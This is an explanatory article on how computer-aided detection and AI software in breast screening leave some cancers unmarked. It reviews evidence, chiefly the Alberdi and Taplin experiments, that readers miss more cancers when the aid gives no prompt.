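# Missed cancers when computer-aided detection gives no prompt in screening mammography

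## How mammograms are screened and what a detection aid adds

Screening mammography uses X-rays to check women who have no breast symptoms, so that cancer can be found early, when treatment works best. Since 1998, the people who interpret these X-rays have been able to use software that marks suspicious areas. The older products are called computer-aided detection, or CAD. Newer ones, usually called AI, use deep learning, in which a program learns what cancer tends to look like from large numbers of past images. Both leave some cancers unmarked. People could miss a cancer they would have found on their own if they search less carefully, or judge more leniently, where the software has marked nothing.

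### One examination, from X-ray to verdict

England's screening programme, for example, invites women every three years from the age of 50 until they turn 71. *Your guide to NHS breast screening* (2025) explains that a mammographer takes two X-rays of each breast, one from above and one from the side. A standard examination therefore consists of four images. After the woman has gone home, a reader, who may be a radiologist, a specially trained radiographer or a breast clinician, looks at the four images and makes one decision, whether to recall her for further tests or return her to routine screening.

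The number of people who read each examination varies by country. The United States normally uses one reader, while the European standard is two, with a third to settle disagreements, according to *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*. England requires double reading for every examination (*Breast screening pathway requirements*, 2025). The two opinions are not always independent. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, examined records from five UK screening services, and at four of them the second reader could see the first reader's decision.

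If neither reader sees a reason to recall the woman, she is not recalled. If they disagree, the case goes to arbitration, where a third reader or a small panel decides. Some services also arbitrate cases that both readers want to recall. Public Health England's *Guidance on who can undertake arbitration* (2016) points out that an arbitrator cannot raise the number of cancers found and can only cut the number of unnecessary recalls. This is because arbitrators see only cases that at least one reader has flagged. A cancer that both readers miss has no further chance of being found until the woman develops symptoms or comes back for her next screen.

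Recalled women attend an assessment clinic. Under the *Clinical guidance for breast cancer screening assessment* (2026), staff there may take more detailed mammograms, scan the breast with ultrasound, examine the woman and, if something still looks wrong, take a tissue sample with a needle. Most of these women do not have cancer. In 2023–24, English services referred 68,664 women for further checks and found cancer in 16,677, about one in four, according to NHS England's *Record breast screening level* (2025). Recall is more common in the United States, where *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* puts it at 10–12% of examinations in everyday practice, compared with roughly 3–7% in organised European programmes.

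### Counting the misses

Cancer is rare among screened women. In 2024–25 the English programme screened 2.15 million women and found 19,291 cancers, or 9.0 per thousand (NHS England, *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10-year high*, 2026). A reader should therefore expect to see about one cancer in every hundred examinations.

A reader's performance is measured by sensitivity, the share of cancers that the reader recalls, and specificity, the share of cancer-free cases that the reader does not recall. For a detection aid, the same measures are based on what it flags. Because so few of the women screened have cancer, a small change in specificity affects many women. A drop of one percentage point across the English programme would mean recalling about 21,000 more healthy women a year, which is more than the number of cancers the programme finds.

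Sensitivity is much the harder of the two to measure. Women with a negative result have no further tests, so nobody knows at the time which cancers the readers missed. Programmes therefore wait and count interval cancers, which are found after a negative screen and before the next one is due. England's programme counts them for 36 months and *Flemish breast cancer screening programme* for 24, so raw rates from different countries are not directly comparable.

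An interval cancer can occur without anyone having made a mistake. About 3 in every 1,000 women screened in England later have one, according to the NHS guidance *Breast screening* (2024). When reviewers go back to the earlier mammogram, they find no visible cancer in about 80% of cases. In another 13% the signs were so subtle that most readers would have missed them, and in 7% most readers would have detected them. Research elsewhere has produced similar results. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* cites 20–25% as visible when reviewers know what they are looking for.

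At the English proportions, one year's screening of 2.15 million women would be followed by roughly 6,500 interval cancers. About 450 would be cancers that most readers should have caught, and more than 5,000 would have been invisible at screening. If a detection aid caused readers to miss a hundred more cancers a year across the country, the interval cancer rate would barely change, so the effect would be hard to detect from that rate.

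Interval counts also leave out slow-growing cancers that a reader missed and the next screen found. Kelly and colleagues followed 115,973 women for 39 months, which included the next screen, and recorded 876 cancers found at the original screen, 336 interval cancers and 789 found at the next screen. The AI system in the study had a sensitivity of 91% when the researchers counted only cancers found at the original screen, and 54% when they counted all the cancers. The first human reader's sensitivity by that second measure was 44%. Many of the later cancers may not have been visible on the original mammograms, but two studies can still report very different sensitivities for equally good readers if one has a longer follow-up.

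### What the software shows the reader

In *Computer Aided Detection*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues describe the usual routine for using CAD. The reader first interprets the mammogram without CAD, then switches on the software and sees a copy of the images with marks, called prompts, on the regions it has picked out. They then check whether they overlooked any of these regions and revise their decision if necessary. The reader still decides whether a marked area is cancer.

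This order of work should prevent the harm described above if the first reading is careful, because the reader reaches a view before the software shows a prompt or fails to show one. But a reader who knows that prompts are coming may look less carefully.

*Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* (Gilbert, Astley and colleagues, 2008) describes the prompts that readers saw. The software, ImageChecker, marked suspected masses with an asterisk and suspected microcalcifications, tiny specks of calcium that can be an early sign of cancer, with a triangle. Stronger evidence produced a larger symbol. The software scored each suspicious area and showed a prompt only if the score passed a set threshold. The researchers adjusted the thresholds to catch about 85% of masses and 98% of calcifications. At those thresholds, it also showed an average of 1.5 false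 mass prompts and 1.0 false calcification prompts per four-image examination.

In the same study, 64% of cancer-free examinations carried at least one prompt. At that rate, a thousand screened women would include about 630 with prompts but no cancer, and about nine with a cancer that screening finds. Readers had to learn to dismiss false prompts, and Gilbert's team trained them to do so with practice sets in which the share of cancers fell in steps from 25% to 5%. Nearly all the examinations without prompts were also normal, so a reader who took the absence of prompts as reassurance would almost always be right and could easily come to rely on it.

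AI aids can produce more than marks. The Google system that Kelly and colleagues tested takes in the four standard images and returns a decision for the whole examination and for each breast, along with the regions it finds suspicious. Other systems give the examination a score. What a system flags still depends on a threshold. When the researchers ran the Google system silently at two London services, it initially flagged 11.3% of examinations at one and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. After the researchers chose a stricter threshold, the system's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. The absence of a mark therefore means only that an area scored below the chosen threshold, and the same cancer could be marked at one hospital but not at another.

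### How the aid misses and how the reader misses

Alberdi and colleagues point out that CAD can miss a cancer in two ways. It may place no prompts on the mammogram, which leaves the cancer unmarked, or it may place prompts only in the wrong places, which makes the cancer wrongly marked. A mammogram with no prompts looks like an all-clear, whereas false prompts send the reader back to the images, though to the wrong part of them.

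Among 312 cancer cases in the study by Gilbert and colleagues, the software prompted the site of the cancer in 119, prompted only other places in 85 and prompted nothing at all in 108. The software performed better than these proportions suggest, because the mammograms dated from 1996 and doctors diagnosed most of the cancers only later, some of them after the next screen in 1999. In many cases there may have been little or nothing to mark.

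A detection aid can also get credit for flagging the right woman when it has marked the wrong spot. The AI system studied by Kelly and colleagues flagged a quarter of the examinations that preceded an interval cancer, but it located the exact lesion in only 58% of those it flagged. In the rest, a reader who followed the marks could have inspected the wrong spot, found it harmless and sent the woman home.

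The worry that readers will miss cancers the computer doesn't mark came to mammography from aviation. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, gave people a simulated flight task, with or without a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended what to do. There were 80 student volunteers, half of them with the computer, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000). The students also had ordinary instruments, and the researchers told them that these were always right, while the computer was very reliable but not perfect. Even so, the students with the computer made more errors than those without it, notably by failing to respond to events that it had not reported.

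Psychologists call this an omission error, a failure to act because an automated aid gave no warning. It is one result of automation bias, the tendency to give an aid's output more weight than it deserves. A related study, *Automation*, compared performance on exactly the same events with and without an aid. It attributed the omission errors to the aid's presence, but found that people with the aid did modestly better on the events it handled correctly. The problem does not seem confined to students. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of this research, reports that experts become complacent too and that simple practice does not cure it.

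In screening, the equivalent is a reader who does not recall a woman because the software put no prompt on her cancer. It is hard to establish that the missing prompt caused the error. In the experiment, a flight instrument gave a clear and correct reading, so anyone who checked it would have known. But mammograms are often ambiguous, and cancers that software fails to mark may well be difficult for people too, so a reader who misses one might have missed it without the aid. Showing an omission error therefore requires comparing how readers do on the same cancers with and without the aid, which researchers began to do in 2004.

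Harold Kundel, Calvin Nodine and their colleagues tracked the eyes of clinicians looking for lung nodules on chest X-rays. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* (Wu and Wolfe, 2019) summarises the results. In about 30% of misses, the clinician never looked at the nodule, which is a search error. In about 25%, the clinician looked at it only briefly, a recognition error. In the other 45%, the clinician looked at it long or repeatedly but did not report it, a decision error. The cutoff between a brief and a long look in that work was 600 milliseconds, according to *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation*. These shares are for lung nodules, but *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* describes the three errors as about equally common in several fields, including breast imaging.

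CAD's designers intended it to point out features that readers overlook, and a prompt can certainly draw a reader's eyes to a place they skipped. It helps less when the reader has already studied the lesion and dismissed it, unless the reader also treats the prompt as evidence. The absence of a prompt could in principle contribute to both kinds of miss, by leading the reader to end the search early or to judge a doubtful lesion normal. Asking readers which of these happened would not settle much, because people remember little of their own searches. Wu and Wolfe describe an experiment in which people who had just searched a scene were no better at saying where they had looked than at guessing where someone else would have looked.

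How much a detection aid can affect the reading depends on where it is used in the process. When prompts come after reading, as in the CAD routine, the reader forms an opinion before seeing the marks. When prompts come during reading, the marks or score are available from the start, so the reader does not first look at the images unaided. When AI acts as a separate second reader, its recall decision replaces one of the two human opinions, and people arbitrate if it disagrees with the remaining reader. When AI sorts examinations before reading, it scores every examination, and the score determines whether one person or two will read it.

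## Which cancers detection aids leave unmarked

Published miss rates for detection aids range from about 10% of cancers to more than 80%. Much of that variation comes from which cancers were tested, and much of the rest from the threshold for marking. Most of the studies count a cancer as missed if the aid put no mark in the right place, so their figures include both cases with no marks and cases marked only in the wrong place.

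### Older CAD on easy and hard cancers

Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) report in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* that early evaluations of R2 ImageChecker found a sensitivity of around 90%, with an average of 2.06 prompts per case. Similarly, CAD never marked 34 of 341 cancers (10%) at a busy US practice, according to Batchelor (2006) in *Breast CAD put to the test in high-volume community practice*. Yet in a UK trial that Alberdi's team followed up, ImageChecker missed between 27% and 35% of the cancers in the test sets. Screening had found 40 of the cancers in those sets. The other 20, a third of the total, were interval cancers that a panel of radiologists classed as missed at screening.

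Ciatto, Rosselli Del Turco and colleagues (2003), in *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, tested a different CAD product only on interval cancers. They used 31 mammograms from Florence's screening programme that were originally reported as negative, all from women who developed cancer within the next two years. Eleven were called false negatives because the abnormality was clear enough that a reviewer who did not know the outcome would have wanted further tests. The other 20 showed only minimal signs, which are easier to see once you know where the cancer turned up.

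CAD marked 10 of the 11 false negatives but only 5 of the 20 cancers with minimal signs. (The paper gives the total marked as 16 of 31, but these two groups add up to 15, which agrees with its count elsewhere of 16 unmarked cancers.) The same software had marked 94.1% of an earlier set of screen-detected cancers. It therefore did about as well on visible cancers that readers had overlooked, but much worse on cancers that were barely visible.

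Two features of the test set biased the result in opposite directions. For 18 of the 31 cancers, the programme had taken only one view of each breast, which gave the software fewer images to analyse. But the set left out interval cancers with no visible sign on the earlier mammogram, which Ciatto and colleagues put at about 62% of all interval cancers. CAD would have marked far fewer than half of all interval cancers.

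### The same cancers read with and without CAD

Nineteen radiologists read these 31 mammograms, mixed with 89 from women who stayed free of cancer, first unaided and then one to two weeks later with a printout of the CAD marks. Sensitivity rose from 32.2% to 42.1%, and recall of cancer-free women rose from 16.9% to 23.9%. The gain was somewhat larger for the false negatives (50.2% to 62.6%) than for the cancers with minimal signs (22.3% to 30.7%).

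Those figures could not have gone down, though, because Ciatto and colleagues scored a cancer as found if a radiologist reported it unaided, even if the radiologist then passed over it with CAD. They assumed that readers would use CAD only to add recalls, as its designers intended.

In each session, the 19 radiologists made 304 readings of the 16 cancers that CAD had not marked. They reported a suspicion of cancer in 77 of these readings (25%) without CAD but in only 31 (10%) with it. The 46 lost detections would cancel most of the benefit under the scoring rule, which credited CAD with 58 extra detections, all on cancers it had marked. With both counted, sensitivity would have risen from 32.2% to 34.3% at most.

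This suggests, but does not prove, that the missing marks dissuaded readers from recalling women, which is how Ciatto and colleagues interpret the risk. The CAD session always came second, and no group read the set twice without CAD, so the radiologists may have recalled fewer women the second time regardless of the marks. The recall rates cannot rule this out, because the same scoring rule also kept them from falling. Some of the original 77 suspicions may have been lucky guesses, since unaided readers reported cancers with minimal signs only slightly more often than they recalled healthy women. CAD placed an average of 2.8 marks per case, so it probably marked the wrong place on many of the 16 cancer mammograms rather than leaving them unmarked.

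### What current AI misses

In 2025, Ok Hee Woo and colleagues in South Korea published a much larger study in *Radiology* of the cancers that AI misses. They ran a commercial system, Lunit Insight MMG, on the mammograms of 1,082 women with 1,097 invasive cancers. It missed 154 of the cancers, or 14%, according to Yee's *Particular breast cancer features contribute to AI-mammography misses*.

The miss rate varied by tumour subtype. The AI missed 17.2% of luminal cancers, which have receptors for the hormones oestrogen or progesterone, and 14.5% of triple-negative cancers, which lack both hormone receptors and high levels of the growth protein HER2. It missed only 9% of HER2-enriched cancers. Sung Eun Song, one of the researchers, gives a likely reason in RSNA's *How Well Does AI Detect Invasive Breast Cancers?*. HER2-positive cancers often have calcifications, which stand out on an X-ray,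 whereas hormone-sensitive cancers tend to look subtler. Hormone-sensitive cancers also make up about 70% of all breast cancers, so a higher miss rate among them affects many more women.

Hall (2025) reports in *New Study Examines Key Factors with False Negatives on AI Mammography Analysis* that the cancers the AI missed were smaller and less advanced on average than those it found. About 82% of the missed cancers measured 2 cm or less, compared with 61% of those found, and 18% had spread to lymph nodes in the armpit, compared with 31%. The women whose cancers were missed were also younger, with an average age of 49.7 years compared with 55.1.

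Three radiologists, who did not know which cancers the AI had missed, judged 95 of the 154 suspicious enough to act on. The researchers then looked for the reason behind each of these 95 misses:

| Reason for the miss | Cancers |
|---|---|
| Dense breast tissue | 56 |
| Location outside the main glandular area | 22 |
| Architectural distortion, where tissue is pulled out of its usual pattern | 12 |
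| Amorphous microcalcifications, specks too faint or small to have a clear shape | 5 |

The unusual locations were most often the layer of fat behind the glandular tissue and the area beneath the nipple, according to Breast360's *Study Identifies Factors that Lead to AI-missed Breast Cancers*. Dense tissue can hide tumours because both appear white on a mammogram. In one 42-year-old woman, it partly hid a spiky 1.1 cm mass that turned out to be an invasive cancer of grade 3, the most aggressive grade. The AI scored the mass too low to mark it, but all three radiologists called it suspicious. Transpara, a competitor to Lunit's product, also did worse in dense breasts in a Norwegian study of 200,000 mammograms, according to DenseBreast-info's *Reduced AI Performance in Dense Breasts* (2026).

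The 14% would not carry over directly to a screening programme. More than 40% of the mammograms in Woo's study fell into the most suspicious category that radiologists use, which made the AI's task easier, but more than 70% of the women had dense breasts, which made it harder. AI-STREAM, a Korean trial described in Yee's *AI-CAD could improve breast cancer detection*, is closer to real screening. Of the 24,543 women screened, 148 were diagnosed with cancer within a year, and Lunit's system missed the cancer in 15 of them (10.1%).

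Like CAD, AI misses far more among interval cancers. Muzna Nanaa, Fiona Gilbert and colleagues ran Lunit's system on UK mammograms that preceded 514 interval cancers. At a specificity of 96%, it flagged 23.5% of the cancers and marked the right place in about three-quarters of those, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI helps out with spotting interval breast cancers*. That left roughly four in five without a correct mark. The cancer's visibility still mattered. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* covers 46 interval cancers after tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that images the breast in thin slices. Its percentages imply that AI correctly marked about 5 of the 8 cancers that reviewers judged missed, and about 5 of the 10 that had shown small but significant signs.

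Few studies separate unmarked cancers from wrongly marked ones, but *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* does so for 18 interval cancers in women with earlier breast surgery or biopsy clips. The AI scored eight of the examinations as low risk, which would have looked like an all-clear to a reader. It marked the wrong part of the breast in seven others and found the cancer in the remaining three.

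### The same cancer at two thresholds

Imaging Technology News published a mammogram of a ductal carcinoma that the same AI software marked at a threshold of 2.91 but not at 3.06.

A 2025 study by Iris Chen and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles shows how many cancers such a change can affect. They ran Transpara on 26,693 past screening mammograms, and it sorted them into low, intermediate and elevated risk. The researchers then calculated its results twice, first counting only elevated risk as positive and then adding intermediate risk. AuntMinnie's *AI interpretation leads to high NPV, recall rates in breast imaging* gives the figures, alongside those of the radiologists who had originally read the mammograms without AI:

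| | Sensitivity | Recall rate | Cancers missed per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 88.6% | 7.2% | 11 |
| AI, elevated risk only | 74.4% | 14.0% | 26 |
| AI, elevated or intermediate risk | 94.0% | 41.8% | 6 |

About 20 in every 100 cancers fell in the intermediate band. If a clinic displayed only elevated-risk results, its readers would see no flag on these women's examinations. Displaying intermediate results too would flag them, but it would also raise the share of all examinations flagged from one in seven to two in five. The intermediate band produced 7,365 false alarms and the elevated band another 3,625 (Hall, 2025, *Large Mammography Study Shows Mixed Results with AI in Breast Cancer Screening*).

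Even these sensitivities may overstate how many cancers a reader would find marked, because Chen's team checked only whether the AI had flagged the examination, not whether it had marked the right spot.

Negative predictive value, the share of unflagged examinations that are free of cancer, barely changed with the threshold because cancer is so rare. It was 99.8% at the stricter threshold and 99.9% at the looser one, although the AI missed about four times as many cancers at the stricter one. Chen and colleagues noted that the AI's missed cancers were few and mostly small, and concluded that radiologists could probably trust low-risk results in a programme that screens every year. That conclusion is harder to accept for England, where women wait three years between screens.

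Zeng, Houssami and colleagues (2024), in *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, found the same trade-off between false alarms and missed cancers when they pooled results from earlier studies of Transpara. With the threshold at 3 on its ten-point scale, the system gave false alarms on 72% of examinations and missed 2 cancers per 10,000. At 9, it gave false alarms on 11% and missed 12 per 10,000. The share of cancers an aid leaves unmarked is therefore hard to interpret without the threshold and the false-alarm rate.

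### Why people miss many of the same cancers

Readers and software work from the same X-rays, so a tumour that is tiny, faint or hidden behind dense tissue is hard for both to detect. Song told RSNA that radiologists had also missed about a third of the cancers the AI missed in the *Radiology* study.

In AI-STREAM, the AI missed 15 cancers, of which radiologists found 12 and missed 3. Radiologists also missed 5 cancers that the AI found, bringing their total to 8. The AI therefore missed 3 of the 8 cancers that radiologists missed, but only 12 of the 140 they found. The numbers are small, but if the two sets of misses were unrelated, you would expect about 1 cancer to be missed by both instead of the 3 observed.

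However, the overlap is far from complete. In *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers*, van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues (2025) examined 26 cancers on which Lunit's system and at least one human reader had disagreed. The 15 that the AI missed had a median size of 9 mm, while the 11 that people missed had a median of 21 mm. Fourteen radiologists who looked at the cancers again were also more likely to rate the human-missed ones as very visible. People sometimes overlook fairly large, visible lesions, and an aid is best placed to prevent those misses. Readers in turn have information that the AI lacks. Neither Lunit's system in AI-STREAM nor Transpara in the Californian study used earlier mammograms, so neither could detect changes since the last screen.

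Readers and detection aids often miss the same cancers, so readers will do worse on unmarked cancers than on marked ones even if the aid has no effect on how they read. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, for example, an AI system read each mammogram first and a person read it second. The second reader missed a cancer in 45 readings, and the AI had also missed it in 32 of these.

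The Florence data illustrate how large this built-in difference can be. Before the radiologists had seen any CAD marks, they reported about 40% of the cancers that CAD went on to mark and 25% of those it did not. The 10% of unmarked cancers they reported with CAD should therefore be compared with that 25%, not with their rate on marked cancers. When readers using CAD did unexpectedly badly on cancers it had not prompted, Alberdi and colleagues recruited a second group to read the same mammograms without CAD, to provide an unaided figure for comparison.

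## The first experiments on cancers the aid did not prompt

In the UK, the first evidence on cancers that CAD does not prompt was a by-product of a trial about staffing. The trial tested whether a less qualified reader, particularly a radiographer, could replace a radiologist as second reader with help from CAD.

### A trial with no average effect

*Impact of computer-aided detection prompts on the sensitivity and specificity of screening* (Taylor, Champness and colleagues, 2005) reports the results of work commissioned by the NHS's Health Technology Assessment programme. Fifty readers from five English screening centres took part: 30 radiologists, 15 radiographers and five breast clinicians. Each read the same 180 cases, 60 of which were cancers, once with ImageChecker's prompts and once without, at least a week apart. The researchers randomised the order for each reader, so practice or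 memory should not have favoured either condition.

CAD made no measurable difference to sensitivity or specificity. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity was 76% to 80% both with and without CAD, and the intervals for specificity were almost identical. Radiographers did about as well as radiologists.

Taylor's team then ran a second experiment with cases more favourable to CAD. A film reader had previously missed all 44 cancers in the new set of 120 cases, and the researchers favoured cancers that CAD had prompted. Thirty-five readers found 81% of the cancers with CAD and 78% without, a gain that was just short of statistical significance. The team concluded that CAD would add to the screening programme's costs without an established benefit.

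Neither experiment could show much about the cancers that CAD missed, because there were few of them. In the first experiment, CAD missed only about 16 of the 60 cancers, and on most of those it placed prompts in the wrong part of the mammogram. The researchers divided the 180 cases into three sets of 60, and each set contained only one or two cancers with no prompts at all.

In *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) studied how readers did on cancers that the software had not prompted. Most of the group worked at a centre for software reliability, and they treated the reader and the software as two components of one system. To predict how often such a system fails, they needed to know how often the reader fails when the software already has. The trial had too few CAD failures for a good estimate, so the group assembled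 a new test set with many of them.

### Twenty missed cancers in sixty cases

The new set had 60 cases, 30 of them cancers. CAD had correctly marked 10 of the cancers, wrongly marked 11 and left 9 unmarked, so it had missed 20 of the 30. (The paper's abstract says half the cancers had incorrect output, but the text and the table of cases give 20.) The mammograms came from ImageChecker's developers, who had a store of cases for training the software.

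Alberdi and colleagues did not want readers to realise how badly CAD was doing, in case they changed how they used it. They therefore made the set look like a fourth set from the trial. It had the same number of cases as the earlier sets, only five more cancers than the earlier set with the most, and nearly as many cancers that CAD marked correctly. Nobody told the readers that CAD would miss more cancers than before.

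The new set was not perfectly disguised, though. CAD placed no prompts on 27 of the 60 cases, compared with at most 13 in any trial set. (The paper's text gives CAD's specificity on the new set as 27%, in line with the trial, but the table shows no prompts on 18 of the 30 cancer-free cases, which is 60%.) The absence of prompts was also a less reliable sign that a case was free of cancer. One in three cases without prompts in the new set were cancers, compared with between one in twelve and one in four in the trial sets.

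Twenty readers, all of whom had been in the trial, took part in this first experiment, Study 1. They went through the set once and were told to study the films first and then a paper printout of the prompts. For each case they chose recall, no recall, or one of two intermediate answers for cases they would want to discuss.

Readers in Study 1 recalled 52% of the cancers on average, and individual scores ranged from 27% to 70%. Readers using CAD in the trial had recalled 76%.

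The unmarked cancers were the main reason. Readers recalled only 21% of them, and about two-fifths of those correct decisions came from a single cancer that 16 of the 20 readers recalled. At least 18 readers missed each of seven others, and all 20 missed two of those.

Alberdi and colleagues had not expected this and saw two possible explanations: the missing prompts had misled the readers, or the cancers were simply hard to see. Study 1 could not distinguish between the two because nobody had read the set without CAD.

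### The same cases without CAD

The team therefore ran Study 2, in which 19 readers who had not taken part in Study 1 went through the same 60 cases without prompts. Eleven of them had been in the trial. The table shows the percentage of correct decisions in each study. A decision was correct if the reader recalled a woman with cancer or did not recall a woman without it.

| Type of case | Number of cases | With CAD (Study 1) | Without CAD (Study 2) |
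|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked cancer | 9 | 21% | 46% |
| Wrongly marked cancer | 11 | 53% | 66% |
| Correctly marked cancer | 10 | 81% | 90% |
| No cancer, no prompts | 18 | 94% | 88% |
| No cancer, false prompts | 12 | 92% | 87% |

Both explanations seem partly true. The unmarked cancers were hard, since readers without CAD missed more than half of them. But readers with CAD missed far more, and the 25-point gap was statistically significant, as was the 13-point gap on wrongly marked cancers. Readers with CAD also missed more of the correctly marked cancers, which is odd because a prompt in the right place ought to have helped, but that 9-point gap was not statistically significant.

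Across all 30 cancers, sensitivity was 52% with CAD and 68% without. Specificity was slightly higher with CAD (90% compared with 86%), but not significantly so. Among women without cancer, the only significant difference was in cases with no prompts, where readers using CAD made fewer unnecessary recalls. Readers using CAD therefore recalled fewer women when there were no prompts, whether or not the women had cancer, so the drop in unnecessary recalls came with more missed cancers.

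### Cancers that nobody could see

Some of the 30 cancers may not have been visible on the mammograms. To check, Alberdi and colleagues asked six of the most experienced readers from Study 2 to look at all 30 again, this time knowing each cancer's location and type. These judges estimated what share of readers would recall each one. Their estimates had a correlation of 0.84 with the actual results of Study 2.

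For seven of the cancers, at least three judges thought that very few or no readers would recall the woman. Judges said five of these were invisible even through a magnifying glass. The team kept one of the seven because at least two judges called it visible but difficult, and reclassified the other six as normal cases. Four of the six were unmarked and two were wrongly marked. Most were calcifications in dense breasts on films of poor technical quality.

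With those six cancers removed, sensitivity rose to 61% with CAD and 73% without. It was 33% with CAD and 54% without for the five remaining unmarked cancers, and 55% and 67% for the nine remaining wrongly marked ones. All three differences were still statistically significant, so invisible cancers cannot account for the result. But an estimate based on five cancers depends heavily on which five they are, however many people read them.

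Judging roughly from the percentages before and after the check, readers without CAD recalled about 36% of the four unmarked cancers that the team removed, and readers with CAD about 6%. This gap is even wider than the one on the visible cancers. If the judges were right, readers without CAD could not have been recognising these tumours. They may have recalled the women because the films were dense and of poor quality and something about them looked doubtful.

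Nobody could see the tumours in these four cases, so less careful searching cannot explain the gap. The gap suggests that readers with CAD were less willing to recall a doubtful case, whether or not they also searched less carefully. In *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) later described both a shortened search and a higher threshold for recall as possible causes of omission errors.

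### How much of the gap came from CAD

The main weakness is that different people read the set in the two studies, and they were not randomly assigned. Alberdi and colleagues would have preferred to randomise, but they thought of Study 2 only after seeing the results of Study 1. They describe the groups as equivalent in experience and qualifications, but 12 of the 20 readers in Study 1 were radiologists, compared with 6 of the 19 in Study 2, which had more breast clinicians. The mix of professions probably doesn't explain the poor results with CAD, since radiologists in the trial had been at least as sensitive as radiographers.

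A difference in strictness is harder to rule out. Some readers, and perhaps some screening centres, need more convincing than others before they recall a woman. The readers in Study 1 recalled fewer women in every row of the table, including women whose cancers CAD had marked correctly, as we would expect if they were simply stricter.

A rough calculation shows how much strictness could matter. For correctly marked cancers, the odds of recall were about 9 to 1 in Study 2 and about 4 to 1 in Study 1. Suppose this difference came entirely from strictness, and strictness lowers the odds by the same factor for every kind of case. Readers as strict as those in Study 1 would then have recalled about 29% of the unmarked cancers without CAD, compared with the 46% that Study 2's readers recalled. Study 1's readers actually recalled 21%. For the five unmarked cancers left after the visibility check,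 the same calculation gives 36%, which is close to the 33% observed.

The calculation may exaggerate the problem, because the 9-point gap it starts from could be chance and CAD might itself have made the whole group stricter. Even so, the 25-point gap should not be read as the effect of missing prompts, because an unknown and possibly large part of it may have come from who the readers were. All the readers in Study 1 and 11 of those in Study 2 had also read the trial's cases without CAD. A comparison of their recall rates in those readings would have helped to settle the matter, but the paper does not report one.

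The procedure also differed slightly, in that readers in Study 1 marked suspicious features on a printed copy of the mammogram, while those in Study 2 marked them on a plain diagram of the breasts. It is hard to see how this could have made the gap twice as large for unmarked cancers as for wrongly marked ones.

Half the women in the set had cancer, compared with about one in a hundred in real screening, so the percentages are a poor guide to everyday practice. Alberdi and colleagues had indications that readers adjust to the number of cancers they expect, and they cite a study in which mammographers' accuracy on test sets was only weakly related to their accuracy in the clinic. The high proportion of cancers cannot explain why one group did worse than the other, because both groups read the same set.

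The experiments also lacked some of the usual safeguards. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2005) point out in their follow-up paper, *The use of Computer Aided Detection tools in screening mammography*, that readers in everyday screening can consult earlier mammograms and medical records and often discuss a case with colleagues. Participants in the experiments worked as if they were the only reader.

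Then there is what the readers in Study 1 had learned about CAD. In the trial it had marked roughly 65–73% of the cancers in each set. In the new set it marked 33%, and nobody warned them. Ten of the 20 filled in a questionnaire afterwards, and several had clearly not noticed:

- Eight thought the new set had the same proportion of cancers as the trial sets, or fewer.
- Eight thought the cases were as easy to read as before, or easier.
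- Five found the prompts more useful than in the trial, because fewer of them were distracting.
- Four thought CAD had missed the same proportion of cancers.

The five who noticed fewer distracting prompts were right, because CAD had put false prompts on only 12 cancer-free cases, compared with at least 29 in each trial set. But they took this as a sign that the aid was working better, when it was marking a much smaller share of the cancers. Ten replies are too few to show how common this mistake was, and the questionnaires do not link individual readers' beliefs to the cancers they missed.

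Trusting CAD too much can only do harm if readers let it influence them, so misplaced trust, unlike strictness, is not a rival explanation. It could have made the effect larger than it would be in a clinic, where an aid's performance would not normally drop by half overnight. But readers in a clinic have more reason to find the absence of prompts reassuring, because nearly all the unprompted mammograms they see are normal. We cannot tell from the experiment which of these two differences matters more.

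### When the same people read with and without prompts

Comparing each reader's decisions with and without CAD removes the problem of mismatched groups. The trial had already made this comparison, and Alberdi and colleagues went back to its data to examine the cancers that CAD had missed. In 89 instances a reader recalled the woman only without CAD, and in 73 only with it. The net loss was 16 detections in roughly 800 readings, or about 2 percentage points, which is too small to distinguish from chance.

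In Studies 1 and 2, the comparable gap across all 20 missed cancers was about 18 points, or 15 after the visibility check. One reason for the difference may be that most of the missed cancers in the trial were wrongly marked, and the later studies found a smaller effect for those. Another possible reason is that the trial compared readers with themselves, so a difference in strictness between groups could not inflate the result.

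The trial data contain better evidence that the absence of prompts affects decisions. When a cancer-free case had no prompts, the same readers recalled it unnecessarily 6 percentage points less often with CAD than without it, a significant difference. They were also more likely to lose a cancer that CAD had missed than one it had marked correctly. Povyakalo, Alberdi and Strigini (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, later reanalysed the trial to estimate CAD's effect on different readers and cases.

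Patient Care Online's *For Mammogram's Meaning, Radiologists Reign Over Computer* describes a larger experiment of the same kind, which Stephen Taplin and colleagues in Seattle ran in 2006. Nineteen radiologists read 341 mammograms with and without CAD, in sessions six months apart. The mammograms included those of 114 women who developed cancer within a year of the mammogram and 113 who developed it in the following year.

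For cancers diagnosed within a year, overall sensitivity barely changed, from 63.2% without CAD to 62% with it. It went from 82.7% to 83.1% for cancers that CAD had marked, and fell from 37.4% to 30.1% for those it had not. The pattern was similar for cancers diagnosed in the second year, and in both periods CAD's effect differed significantly between marked and unmarked lesions. Taplin thought the radiologists might have been deferring to the software rather than trusting their own judgement.

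This is stronger evidence than the gap between Studies 1 and 2. The same radiologists read the same cancers, so neither the difficulty of the cases nor a difference between groups can explain the fall. A fall of about 7 points is also more believable than one of 25, although two-thirds of the women in this set had cancer, an even higher share than in the British studies.
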